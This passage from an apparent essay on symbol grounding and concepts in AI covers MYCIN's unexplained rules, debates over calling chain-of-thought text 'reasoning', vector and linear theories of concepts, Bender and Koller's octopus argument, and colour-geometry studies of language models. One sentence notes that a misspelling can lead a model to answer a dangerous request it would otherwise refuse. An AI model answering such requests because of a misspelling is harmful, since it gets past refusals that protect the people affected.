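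- Symbolic representations are names for the categories, which the system can combine. If "horse" and "stripes" already have their connections to the senses, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

This gives neural networks and symbols different roles in one system, much as in the systems Marcus and Mao favour. It also satisfies Newell and Simon's definition of designation, since the system's behaviour would depend on actual horses. But the zebra is an easy case, and it's hard to see how anyone could define parenthood from visible features alone, since it has no characteristic shape. Harnad holds that combining grounded symbols can produce the rest of a language's vocabulary, but he demonstrates this only for a few simple categories.

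Other philosophers think that a symbol gets its meaning at least partly from its role in inference. This view is most plausible for subjects like chess. A piece is a knight because of how the rules allow it to move, so a chess program that follows the rules may not need a camera to represent knights. The view is less plausible for happiness or dogs, since the three-line network gave both the same inferential role. There is a separate dispute about whether the far richer patterns in ordinary text could ground a language model's words.

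### MYCIN's rules and their missing reasons

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, shows that a program can be useful even when its symbols have no grounding of their own. It diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics, using rules that programmers wrote with physicians' help. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) quotes a rule about corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, is taking corticosteroids, and only circumstantial evidence is available, the rule concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

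The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplies the second factor by one minus the first and adds the result to the first. Factors of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58. According to Clancey, the factors in rules about causes generally combine a judgement of probability with one of costs and benefits. The rule does not record how much of the 0.4 comes from each.

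MYCIN worked backwards from its goals, as the Prolog interpreter does, and put questions to the doctor when it needed information. A doctor could type WHY in response. In one consultation, MYCIN's question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times, and MYCIN printed these reasons:

1. If the patient isn't a compromised host, then the patient isn't immunosuppressed.
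2. If the patient isn't immunosuppressed, then the patient hasn't received corticosteroids.
3. If the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the rule about the three bacteria applies.

The doctor could also ask afterwards how the program had concluded that the patient hadn't received steroids. MYCIN then printed the number of the rule it had used and the last question it had asked the doctor before reaching that conclusion. MYCIN reported its steps accurately, which many later systems could not do. But the WHY command only requested the rule that used a piece of information and what that rule drew a conclusion about. If a programmer had replaced every medical term with a code, the program would have printed the same chain of rules, but the doctor couldn't have understood it.

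MYCIN gave good advice despite its lack of grounding. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation in the Journal of the American Medical Association in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. MYCIN beat the best of the five by only two judgements out of eighty, so the study suggests that it was about as good as the faculty members on such cases.

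William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, discovered how much the rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule was that a patient under 8 should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. This is because the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule contains nothing about bones or teeth. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that in 1975 he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct.

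The missing reason matters in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the harm is discoloured teeth can decide that saving a child's life is more important. MYCIN could make that exception only if someone had written a rule for it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the program could not have regenerated the tetracycline rule if it were deleted, because nothing else in the program implied the rule.

Clancey found other gaps of this kind. MYCIN's rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because the rule writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but the rules didn't record this assumption. MYCIN also tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because the first question's rule had a lower number.

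Human experts have some of the same gaps. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. A doctor can therefore apply a rule well without having its justification in mind. But the doctor knows a great deal about children, teeth and drugs apart from the rule, while MYCIN had access to the patient only through what someone typed.

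Programmers can add some of the missing reasons. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by connecting each to a standard sequence, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholic patients can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. This makes the system more useful to students and adds connections among its symbols, but it doesn't connect any of them to actual lungs, so it doesn't solve Harnad's problem.

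Clancey titled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". In 1993 he wrote that a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He had also noticed that the meanings of MYCIN's concepts tended to broaden as people added rules. Such drift makes a variable's name an unreliable guide to its meaning.

### Calling what language models do "reasoning"

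Neural networks have no HAPPINESS node for a programmer to name, but people still choose words to describe what the networks do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extends McDermott's criticism to these words. She objects to IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and to talk of what the Go program AlphaGo "thought" during a game. Specialists may intend such words as shorthand, but she argues that they mislead the public and can affect how specialists think.

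Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. When programs scored higher than people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, journalists wrote headlines saying that AI had outperformed humans at understanding language. The test measured only a narrow version of that ability, and programs could do well by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions. She also doubted that "learning" was the right word for what machines do, because a person who has learned something can use it in new contexts and machines often could not. She had better grounds for that doubt in 2021 than she would now, when a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems, but her objection to the names of tests doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

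The current dispute is over the word "reasoning", which companies apply to language models they have trained to write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls "reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" wishful mnemonics, a phrase its author learned from Mitchell. Mitchell makes a more limited claim in the article. She says the extra text improves the models' accuracy but doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside the model, and that much of it can be removed.

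Several experiments support her. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. Another study that year found that when openly available models worked on mathematics problems, 30 to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer.

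The experiment with dots is close to McDermott's renaming test, because it removes the meaningful words and leaves the process running. But the comparison has limits, because the words a language model reads are part of its input and can change its answer, as they did in Pashby's family puzzles. This holds even if the model's written steps are not a reliable account of its computation.

One of OpenAI's models solved a famous mathematical problem in May 2026. Asked about it, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He also dismissed the findings of an earlier critical study from Apple as the result of a quirk in models that are now obsolete. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that findings about smaller, open models may not apply to the newest ones.

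The solution is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't establish that the model reached the answer through the written steps. The experiments with dots and irrelevant text also don't establish that the model did no reasoning, since the relevant steps may have occurred in its activation vectors and not in its text.

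## The case that concepts are learned vectors

Connectionists look for concepts in a network's activation vectors. On their view, a network that learns from experience arranges its inputs in a high-dimensional space, and a concept is a position, region or direction in that space. Browning and LeCun use chairs as an example in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. Nobody has managed to write rules that cover every chair, but a network can learn to place images of chairs near one another and then recognise a new chair by how close it falls to that cluster.

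Vectors can be closer together or farther apart, and many human judgements about categories also come in degrees. People are faster to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. A definition of "bird" doesn't predict this, since robins and geese both satisfy it, but in a vector space the robin can lie closer than the goose to the bird vector. The regions for different concepts can also overlap, so a bar stool with a back can count as both a chair and a stool.

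These typicality effects are weaker evidence than they seem. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) note in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that people also show them for even numbers, which have a strict definition. So a concept can have better and worse examples and still have a sharp boundary.

The English past tense provides a different kind of evidence. "Walked" follows a rule and "went" follows none, but "kept", "slept" and "wept" are in between. They end in a *t* sound, as "walked" does, and they change their vowel in the same way. Connectionists call such patterns quasi-regular. A network can learn all these verbs with the same weights, so learning one verb affects how it handles similar ones. A rule-based model could include a memory that groups similar exceptions, but that memory would work much like a network.

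A concept's vector also changes with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about things like a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes, then measured how far each word's vector moved. Different words moved in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. A concept in these models is therefore more like a group of related vectors than a single fixed vector.

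### Adding and subtracting concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is a more specific claim, that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. Suppose a network gave four words these vectors, which are invented and much shorter than real ones:

```
father   = [ 2.0, -1.0]
mother   = [ 2.2,  1.0]
son      = [-1.0, -1.1]
daughter = [-0.9,  0.8]
```

Subtracting the vector for "son" from the vector for "daughter" gives [0.1, 1.9], a direction that changes male to female and leaves the generation almost unchanged. Adding it to the vector for "father" gives [2.1, 0.9], and the nearest word is "mother". In a real network, the direction would usually be spread over many of the vector's numbers.

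If the same direction also turns "king" into "queen", the network has a reusable element for gender, which is part of what the recombination condition requires. Researchers reported this kind of arithmetic in 2013, but it works better for some relations than for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

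Networks don't represent all their concepts as directions, so the strong version of the hypothesis is false. Some language models place the days of the week in a circle, which fits the way the week repeats. Others arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. These findings are consistent with the broader idea that concepts are vectors, since points on a circle are still positions in a space. The psychologist Roger Shepard found a similar circle when he used people's judgements of how alike colours are to place the colours in a space.

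The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, has much support but is hard to disprove. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can always say a counterexample isn't one of those "some". They recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and separate evidence that a network contains information about a concept from evidence that it uses that information.

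"Linear" has several meanings too. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three:

- A flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from other examples.
- The concept has a consistent direction.
- The vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for a compound one.

A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Meeting the third also requires some way to record word order, because the word vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to the same total.

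Researchers have proposed that where directions appear depends on how often words occur together. In two models that Lee and colleagues discuss, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which texts often mention together, but not between companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both relations well. A model can therefore learn a relation without encoding it linearly, which is the form researchers find easiest to detect.

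### Categories within categories

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear hypothesis to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a length as well as a direction. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile then forms a shape with one category at each corner.

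Park and colleagues' theory also predicts that the difference between the vectors for a broad concept and a narrower one within it is at a right angle to the broad concept's vector. In an invented example, if "animal" is [4, 0, 0] and "mammal" is [4, 3, 0], the difference is [0, 3, 0], which is at a right angle to "animal". A model could then move from "mammal" to "bird" without weakening the "animal" part of the vector. Park and colleagues tested the theory on more than 900 concepts in two families of language models, Gemma and LLaMA-3, and reported that the results supported it.

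The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions this test, reporting that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This is partly because two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so finding a right angle is weak evidence about how a model represents the concept of mammals.

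Predicting which categories contain which provides better evidence of hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds directions for attributes and treats one concept as a kind of another if the first scores highly on the second's attributes. For animals, the method scored up to 77 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false relations. It beat the simpler methods in the comparison but still made many mistakes.

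Even if the hierarchy is real, it may arise simply from how often words appear together. Words closer to each other in a tree of categories tend to appear together more often. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proved that, under this assumption, the main directions in a set of word vectors first separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words. Their model of word statistics also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had found.

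A tree of categories in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories, nor that it lacks the concepts. A child might learn that robins are birds partly by hearing the words together, and how a learner acquired a concept doesn't determine what the learner can do with it.

### What vectors explain

The most ambitious defence of this view comes from Piantadosi and colleagues, who are mostly psychologists. They argue that vectors can account for nearly everything people do with concepts, including abilities that earlier theories explained separately. Besides typicality and analogy, their list includes:

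- **Theories.** The concept of an electron depends on concepts such as charge and nucleus, and vectors can stand in such relations to one another.
- **Procedures.** People learn to count and to do algebra, and networks can learn programs.
- **Definitions.** Software can produce a definition from a word's vector, or find the vector that fits a definition. On this view a definition is something people produce from a concept, and the concept itself is the vector.
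- **Concepts made up on the spot.** People can judge what belongs among things to save from a burning house, though no word names that category. A language model can turn the whole phrase into a vector and use it as it would use a word's.

They suggest that the mind stores one set of concept vectors and transforms it differently for each task. This could explain why people find some even numbers more typical than others but can still apply the definition of an even number. One transformation might produce the sense of typicality, while another applies the definition.

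On their account, a vector gets its meaning only from its relations to other vectors and from what the system computes with it. They compare this to the way a computer can store fractions as pairs of whole numbers. To add (1, 2) and (1, 3), it calculates (1×3 + 1×2, 2×3), which is (5, 6), or five sixths. The 2 in (1, 2) is a denominator only because the calculation uses it as one. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had already argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. The same account would give some meaning to the symbols in a four-line Prolog program, but far less, because such a short program leaves so many interpretations open.

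Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the theory. In 2024, no model had the full range of human concepts, and the best language models still had trouble with causal reasoning, analogy and combining concepts. It was also unclear how the numbers in a vector would correspond to activity in the brain. The theory's own requirements can also conflict. Some methods for building structures out of vectors work best when the vectors are random and nearly at right angles, so that the system can tell them apart. But the vectors for dogs and wolves must be close together to explain why people find the animals similar.

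The theory may also explain too much. With suitable operations, vectors can encode any data structure, including the facts and rules of a Prolog program. Vectors could therefore almost certainly do everything concepts do, even if the mind worked entirely by rules. Piantadosi and colleagues list as an open question what evidence could distinguish vector models from the alternatives. The theory makes predictions that are easier to prove wrong when it specifies the geometry, for example that people will confuse concepts whose vectors are close.

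### Whether behaviour is evidence for symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from people's abilities that the mind uses symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues consider three such abilities in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), and argue that the inference no longer works because neural networks now have them too.

The first is compositionality, which is essentially the ability to recombine concepts. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination that probably wasn't in their training data. They still make mistakes that a systematic thinker wouldn't. For example, a misspelling can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they are more likely to misjudge whether an argument is valid when its content conflicts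 with what they know.

The second is productivity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn also discussed. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Mistakes can also create new structures, but language models generally write grammatical text.

The third ability is learning quickly from a few examples, which requires a preference for some explanations over others. Griffiths and colleagues attribute progress here mainly to meta-learning, in which a network is trained to learn new rules. In each round, it gets a few examples of a new rule and has to apply the rule to new cases. Training adjusts the weights over many rounds to improve its performance, and researchers then test it on a rule it hasn't seen. In Marcus's copying example, a network trained this way on many simple rules might well infer "copy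 every digit", while a network without this training learns that the last digit is always 0.

Griffiths and colleagues report that newer architectures aren't enough to ensure systematicity, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still generalise badly. Giving a network the right practice makes much more difference than using a newer architecture.

They conclude that symbols may describe the problem a mind solves without describing how it solves it. They borrow this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the steps and representations it uses. Logic, for instance, specifies which conclusions follow from which premises. A system could get most of these conclusions right without applying rules of logic, and its errors might then show that it wasn't applying them.

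The argument has two large gaps. First, language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, so people may not acquire an ability in the same way a network does. Second, the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which Griffiths and colleagues count as products of symbolic systems, so a follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the networks succeeded because training built a symbol system inside them. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility. Their argument removes a reason for believing in mental symbols, but it doesn't show that there are none.

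### Symbols as tools

Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist who works on AI, thinks symbol systems are mainly external tools. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), he argues that manipulating symbols by strict rules is a skill people learn with effort, not one they are born with. Someone doing long multiplication on paper, for example, breaks a hard problem into easy steps and writes down the results. With practice, people can do some of this in their heads, but only approximately. Lampinen traces the idea to connectionist work from 40 years ago.

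His evidence is that people are bad at formal reasoning. In his first published study, participants worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish mistaken proofs. These errors would be surprising if the mind ran on exact rules, though Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute them to limited memory and attention, as they do people's trouble with hard sentences.

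Lampinen argues against those who, like Marcus, credit the success of language models to symbolic tools. His evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered a system that reasoned in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model only guided the search for a proof, and people translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system reached the silver-medal level. The following year, a system that worked in ordinary language from start to finish reached the gold-medal level. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure made the system more general and better.

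The comparison isn't controlled, because language models improved a great deal in that year, and a 2025 model that had to work in Lean might also have beaten the 2024 system. Symbols may also have played a part even though the newer model worked in ordinary language, because developers often use symbolic checkers to train models to reason. Lampinen accepts that such tools help models learn and check their work. He also thinks that the general-purpose models that recently settled open problems, such as the Jacobian conjecture, probably wrote equations or programs in the process. But he argues that choosing a promising path depends on intuition that comes from experience, not from the tool.

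Marcus's best evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, where the rule is known and only has to be applied. Lampinen's comes from olympiad problems, which require finding an idea that nobody has provided. These are different parts of a task, and a system could need exact symbols to apply a rule and learned intuition to find an idea.

### Real symbols or approximate ones

People who think that concepts are vectors disagree about whether a trained network also contains symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often does. The researchers built vectors from an explicit formula that pairs each element of a structure with its position, and fitted them to the vectors a network had produced. When they replaced the network's vectors with the fitted ones, its behaviour hardly changed. They found this kind of structure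 in seven language models.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in how Llama3-70B continues a sequence such as "dog cup dog, pen sky", where the next word should be "pen". The early layers convert the words into abstract variables, as if recording the pattern A B A. The middle layers predict which variable comes next, and the later layers retrieve the word that variable stands for.

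Lampinen, on the other side, thinks that networks and people internalise symbol systems only in part, and that the result remains fallible and graded. Earlier connectionists said that symbolic descriptions of thought were "sometimes helpful but often misleading". The two sides have much in common, however. McCoy and Taylor Webb, who worked on the study of Llama3-70B, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Griffiths.

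Both sides would expect a symbolic formula to approximate the network closely, so they disagree about what the formula leaves out. If the remainder is noise, it makes sense to say that the network has symbols. But if the network needs the remainder to judge typicality or adjust to context, the symbols are a simplified description of something richer. The most detailed tests by McCoy and colleagues used arithmetic, logic, code and language, which they chose because people have long treated them as symbolic. In at least the first three, the remainder probably matters less than it would elsewhere.

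### Similarity and identity

An older objection from classical theorists is that two occurrences of `parent` in a program are the same symbol, whereas two vectors are only more or less alike. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this worry about "slower than" in the inference from turtles to Ferraris. It also applies across people. Two people with different experiences would have different vectors for "dog", perhaps in spaces with no axes in common, and it's hard to say what would make both vectors concepts of a dog.

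The usual reply is that the relations between concepts matter more than their absolute positions. "Dog" can be closer to "wolf" than to "teapot" in both people's spaces, whatever the coordinates are. Hu and colleagues found such shared relations in language models from several companies. They compared the pattern of similarities among words in one model with the pattern in another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at corresponding layers. The language models matched each other much more closely than they matched simple word vectors based on co-occurrence. The way context shifted words' vectors in one model also helped predict how it would shift the vectors of other words in a second model.

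This explains how different systems could have comparable concepts, but a score of 0.7 is still a degree of similarity. A defender of vectors can add that an inference may need only part of the vector to stay the same. Suppose "slower than" is [3.0, 0.4] in a sentence about animals and [3.0, −0.7] in one about cars. A later layer that uses only the first number will treat the two vectors identically, and the second number can represent what the context adds.

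Similarly, the voltages that stand for 1 in a computer chip are never exactly equal, but they count as the same symbol because the circuit responds to them in the same way. However, engineers design chips to correct these small differences at every step so that they don't build up. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this, so small shifts in a concept could add up to a wrong answer over a long chain of inferences.

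## The case that language models learn words without concepts

Some linguists and philosophers think language models learn only how words relate to each other. In their view, a system trained on text can learn which words go together in enough detail to write fluent essays, without having a concept of anything the words stand for. For example, it can place the vector for "dog" near the vector for "wolf", but that doesn't by itself make either vector about animals.

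The best-known argument that language models learn words without concepts comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to evoke. "Open the window!" is paired with the intent that the listener open a particular window, and understanding the sentence means recovering that intent from the words. Words also have conventional meanings that stay the same across conversations, but these too must connect to something outside language, for instance by giving a way to check whether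 a sentence is true.

A model trained only to predict text receives many examples of linguistic expressions (e) but none of the communicative intents (i) behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets. They compare it to a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on what any program does when it runs. They think it would be plainly unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because the training data lack the information it would need.

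### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way to similar messages. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

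The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about reference. The prediction is that the octopus will eventually fail to pass as a person, because people keep finding new things to talk about. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Developers train today's chatbots on more than form, so their success isn't a clean test of the prediction, but the prediction now looks like the weakest part of the argument.

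Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider an octopus whose impersonation nobody ever detects. It still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The argument then depends on inferring from the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts that nothing inside it represents them.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a person in the room spoke them, but not from recordings. These findings only weakly support the step about coconuts. Television shows things along with words, so the children lacked interaction, which language models don't need to learn fluent German.

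### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp", and would accept a stamp made of glass, a stamp bigger than a house or one that exists only online. No list of past stamps covers these cases, but the stamps all have the same role, which is that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

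According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Reference is an aspect of meaning that is relevant only to some concepts. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it could still have a concept of them, just as people had a concept of water before they knew that water is H₂O.

Piantadosi and Hill also dispute that form carries too little information. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts, much as a physicist can work back from the moon's movements to gravity. They cite a result about dynamical systems, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never received data about zinc ions, yet it often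 arranges a protein correctly around the place where an ion belongs. These examples make it hard to be sure in advance what text leaves out, though nobody has shown that language meets the conditions for the dynamical systems result.

The theory is most vulnerable where its examples depend on other concepts. Someone who understands stamps through letters and payment has usually handled letters and money. Similarly, in Harnad's example, someone can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" because those words are already connected to the senses. The examples therefore show that people can have some concepts without direct contact with their objects, but not that they could have all their concepts this way at once. Piantadosi and Hill add that the right relationships between concepts allow a thinker to determine what a concept refers to. Bender and Koller deny this, and researchers have tested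 part of the claim with colours.

### Colour words and colour space

Colour suits this purpose because a model trained on text has had no visual input, and because scientists have measured which colours look alike to people. The standard CIELAB system represents each colour as a point with three numbers: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points roughly matches how different the two colours look.

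In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They took the 18 most common names and calculated an average position for each in the CIELAB colour space. They then put the names into simple sentences, such as one saying that a skirt is red, and extracted vectors from the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

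They first tested whether pairs of colours that are close in CIELAB are also close in the model. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking of pairs, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. This relation was modest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. They then fitted a linear formula to predict a colour's CIELAB position from the vectors for its names. For BERT's best layer, the formula explained a share of the variation that was 0.76 higher than for scrambled colours. However, simple counts of which words occur near each colour name reached 0.70 to 0.72 on the same measure.

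Text contains a good deal of information about how colours look, and the word counts already hold most of what the formula could use. This counts against the idea that linguistic form carries no such information. It also fits the view that the models learned a pattern among words, since that pattern resembles the one among colours.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) ran a larger study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, with six open models of 2 to 9 billion weights. They used about 8,500 plain colour descriptions in ten languages and 21,000 inventive ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. Their measure of alignment with CIELAB runs from 0 to 1. In samples of 122 plain English descriptions, alignment in the five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. For three of the five,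 the peak came in the starting vectors, before the first layer. Across the full plain English set, alignment peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour word such as "red" and stayed below 0.10 for the rest.

The models' colour geometry matched better between languages, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the starting vectors and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. The samples differed, and small samples tend to raise this measure, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that many languages share and that only weakly resembles colour perception. The low scores in the last layers may mean little, since those layers have to prepare the choice of the next word. A simple classifier using one layer of Mistral 7B told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, though it could have done so by learning which colour words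 are warm. Loyola and colleagues also say that better-aligned layers do better at such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

Bigger models can be compared with people more directly. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgements of colour similarity with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method ignores the colours' names and matches items between two tables of distances, looking for the pairing that best preserves the distances. The comparison showed correspondences between people and models. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the method to people's visual judgements of materials and their verbal descriptions of the same materials. The judgements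 and descriptions matched by broad category but not item by item. Words evidently lose some detail even when the speaker is looking at the object, which limits what any reader could recover from them.

Results for places are similar. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe work from 2021 in which researchers trained small models, called probes, to read properties out of a network's vectors for the names of cities and countries. The probes predicted GPS coordinates and whether two countries share a border better than chance for every language model, and the predictions were better for larger language models.

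### A colour wheel that can turn

Matching relations may still leave open what the states refer to. Suppose a system has six states for six hues spaced evenly around a color wheel, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta, and has only the number of steps between them. Red is one step from yellow, two from green and three from cyan. If the wheel is turned two places, the state for red moves to green, the one for yellow moves to cyan, and so on. Every distance stays the same, so the distances can't determine whether the first state stands for red, green or blue. Counting mirror images, the states can be matched to the hues in twelve ways that preserve every distance. The measure that Loyola and colleagues used depends only on distances, so it couldn't detect such a turn on a perfectly even wheel.

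Real colours are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so a rotated colour space no longer fits the original well. This unevenness makes it possible to match colours without using their names. Text also links "red" to blood and "blue" to the sky, which rules out more of the wrong matches.

A structure that fits colours may fit something else equally well, so even a single best match doesn't settle the question. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that philosophers have worried about this since at least 1928. Correspondences are so common that if they were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything. Williams holds that a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system uses the correspondence and that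 use explains why the system succeeds at a task. For example, rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, with stronger connections between cells for neighbouring places. On one account, a rat plans a short route by running through these connections, and it succeeds because the connections match the layout of the maze.

A language model's match with colours might instead be a by-product of its match with word statistics, and those statistics might explain all of the model's success. The small gap between BERT and simple word counts makes this a serious possibility.

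A few labels would remove much of the ambiguity. On the even wheel, matching one state to an actual hue leaves only two possible arrangements, and matching a second leaves one, unless the second hue is opposite the first. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which language models needed only a few examples to match colour words to numerical coordinates. Similarly, the octopus might need to encounter only a few labelled objects, such as coconuts, to know what many of its words refer to. But the coordinates in those experiments were themselves text, so a critic can say that the models only connected some symbols to others.

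### Words that refer through a community

Many philosophers think that the relations inside a speaker's head don't determine reference. People who never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and know almost nothing about him can still refer to him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in the same way, because they learn from what that community wrote. On this view, the octopus could also refer to coconuts.

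But joining the community may take more than copying its habits. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this theory of reference, held that speakers must intend to refer to the same thing as others do. It is controversial whether language models have this intention. Millière and Buckner would like to see experiments on whether models defer to other speakers in the right way.

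This reply also concerns words more than concepts. A photocopied biography of Peano refers to Peano, even though the photocopier has no concept of him. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a language model writes new sentences, whose meaning can't simply come from a human author. But the words in a new sentence could still refer because of how people have used them, even if no state inside the model stands for Peano.

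### Training as a link to the world

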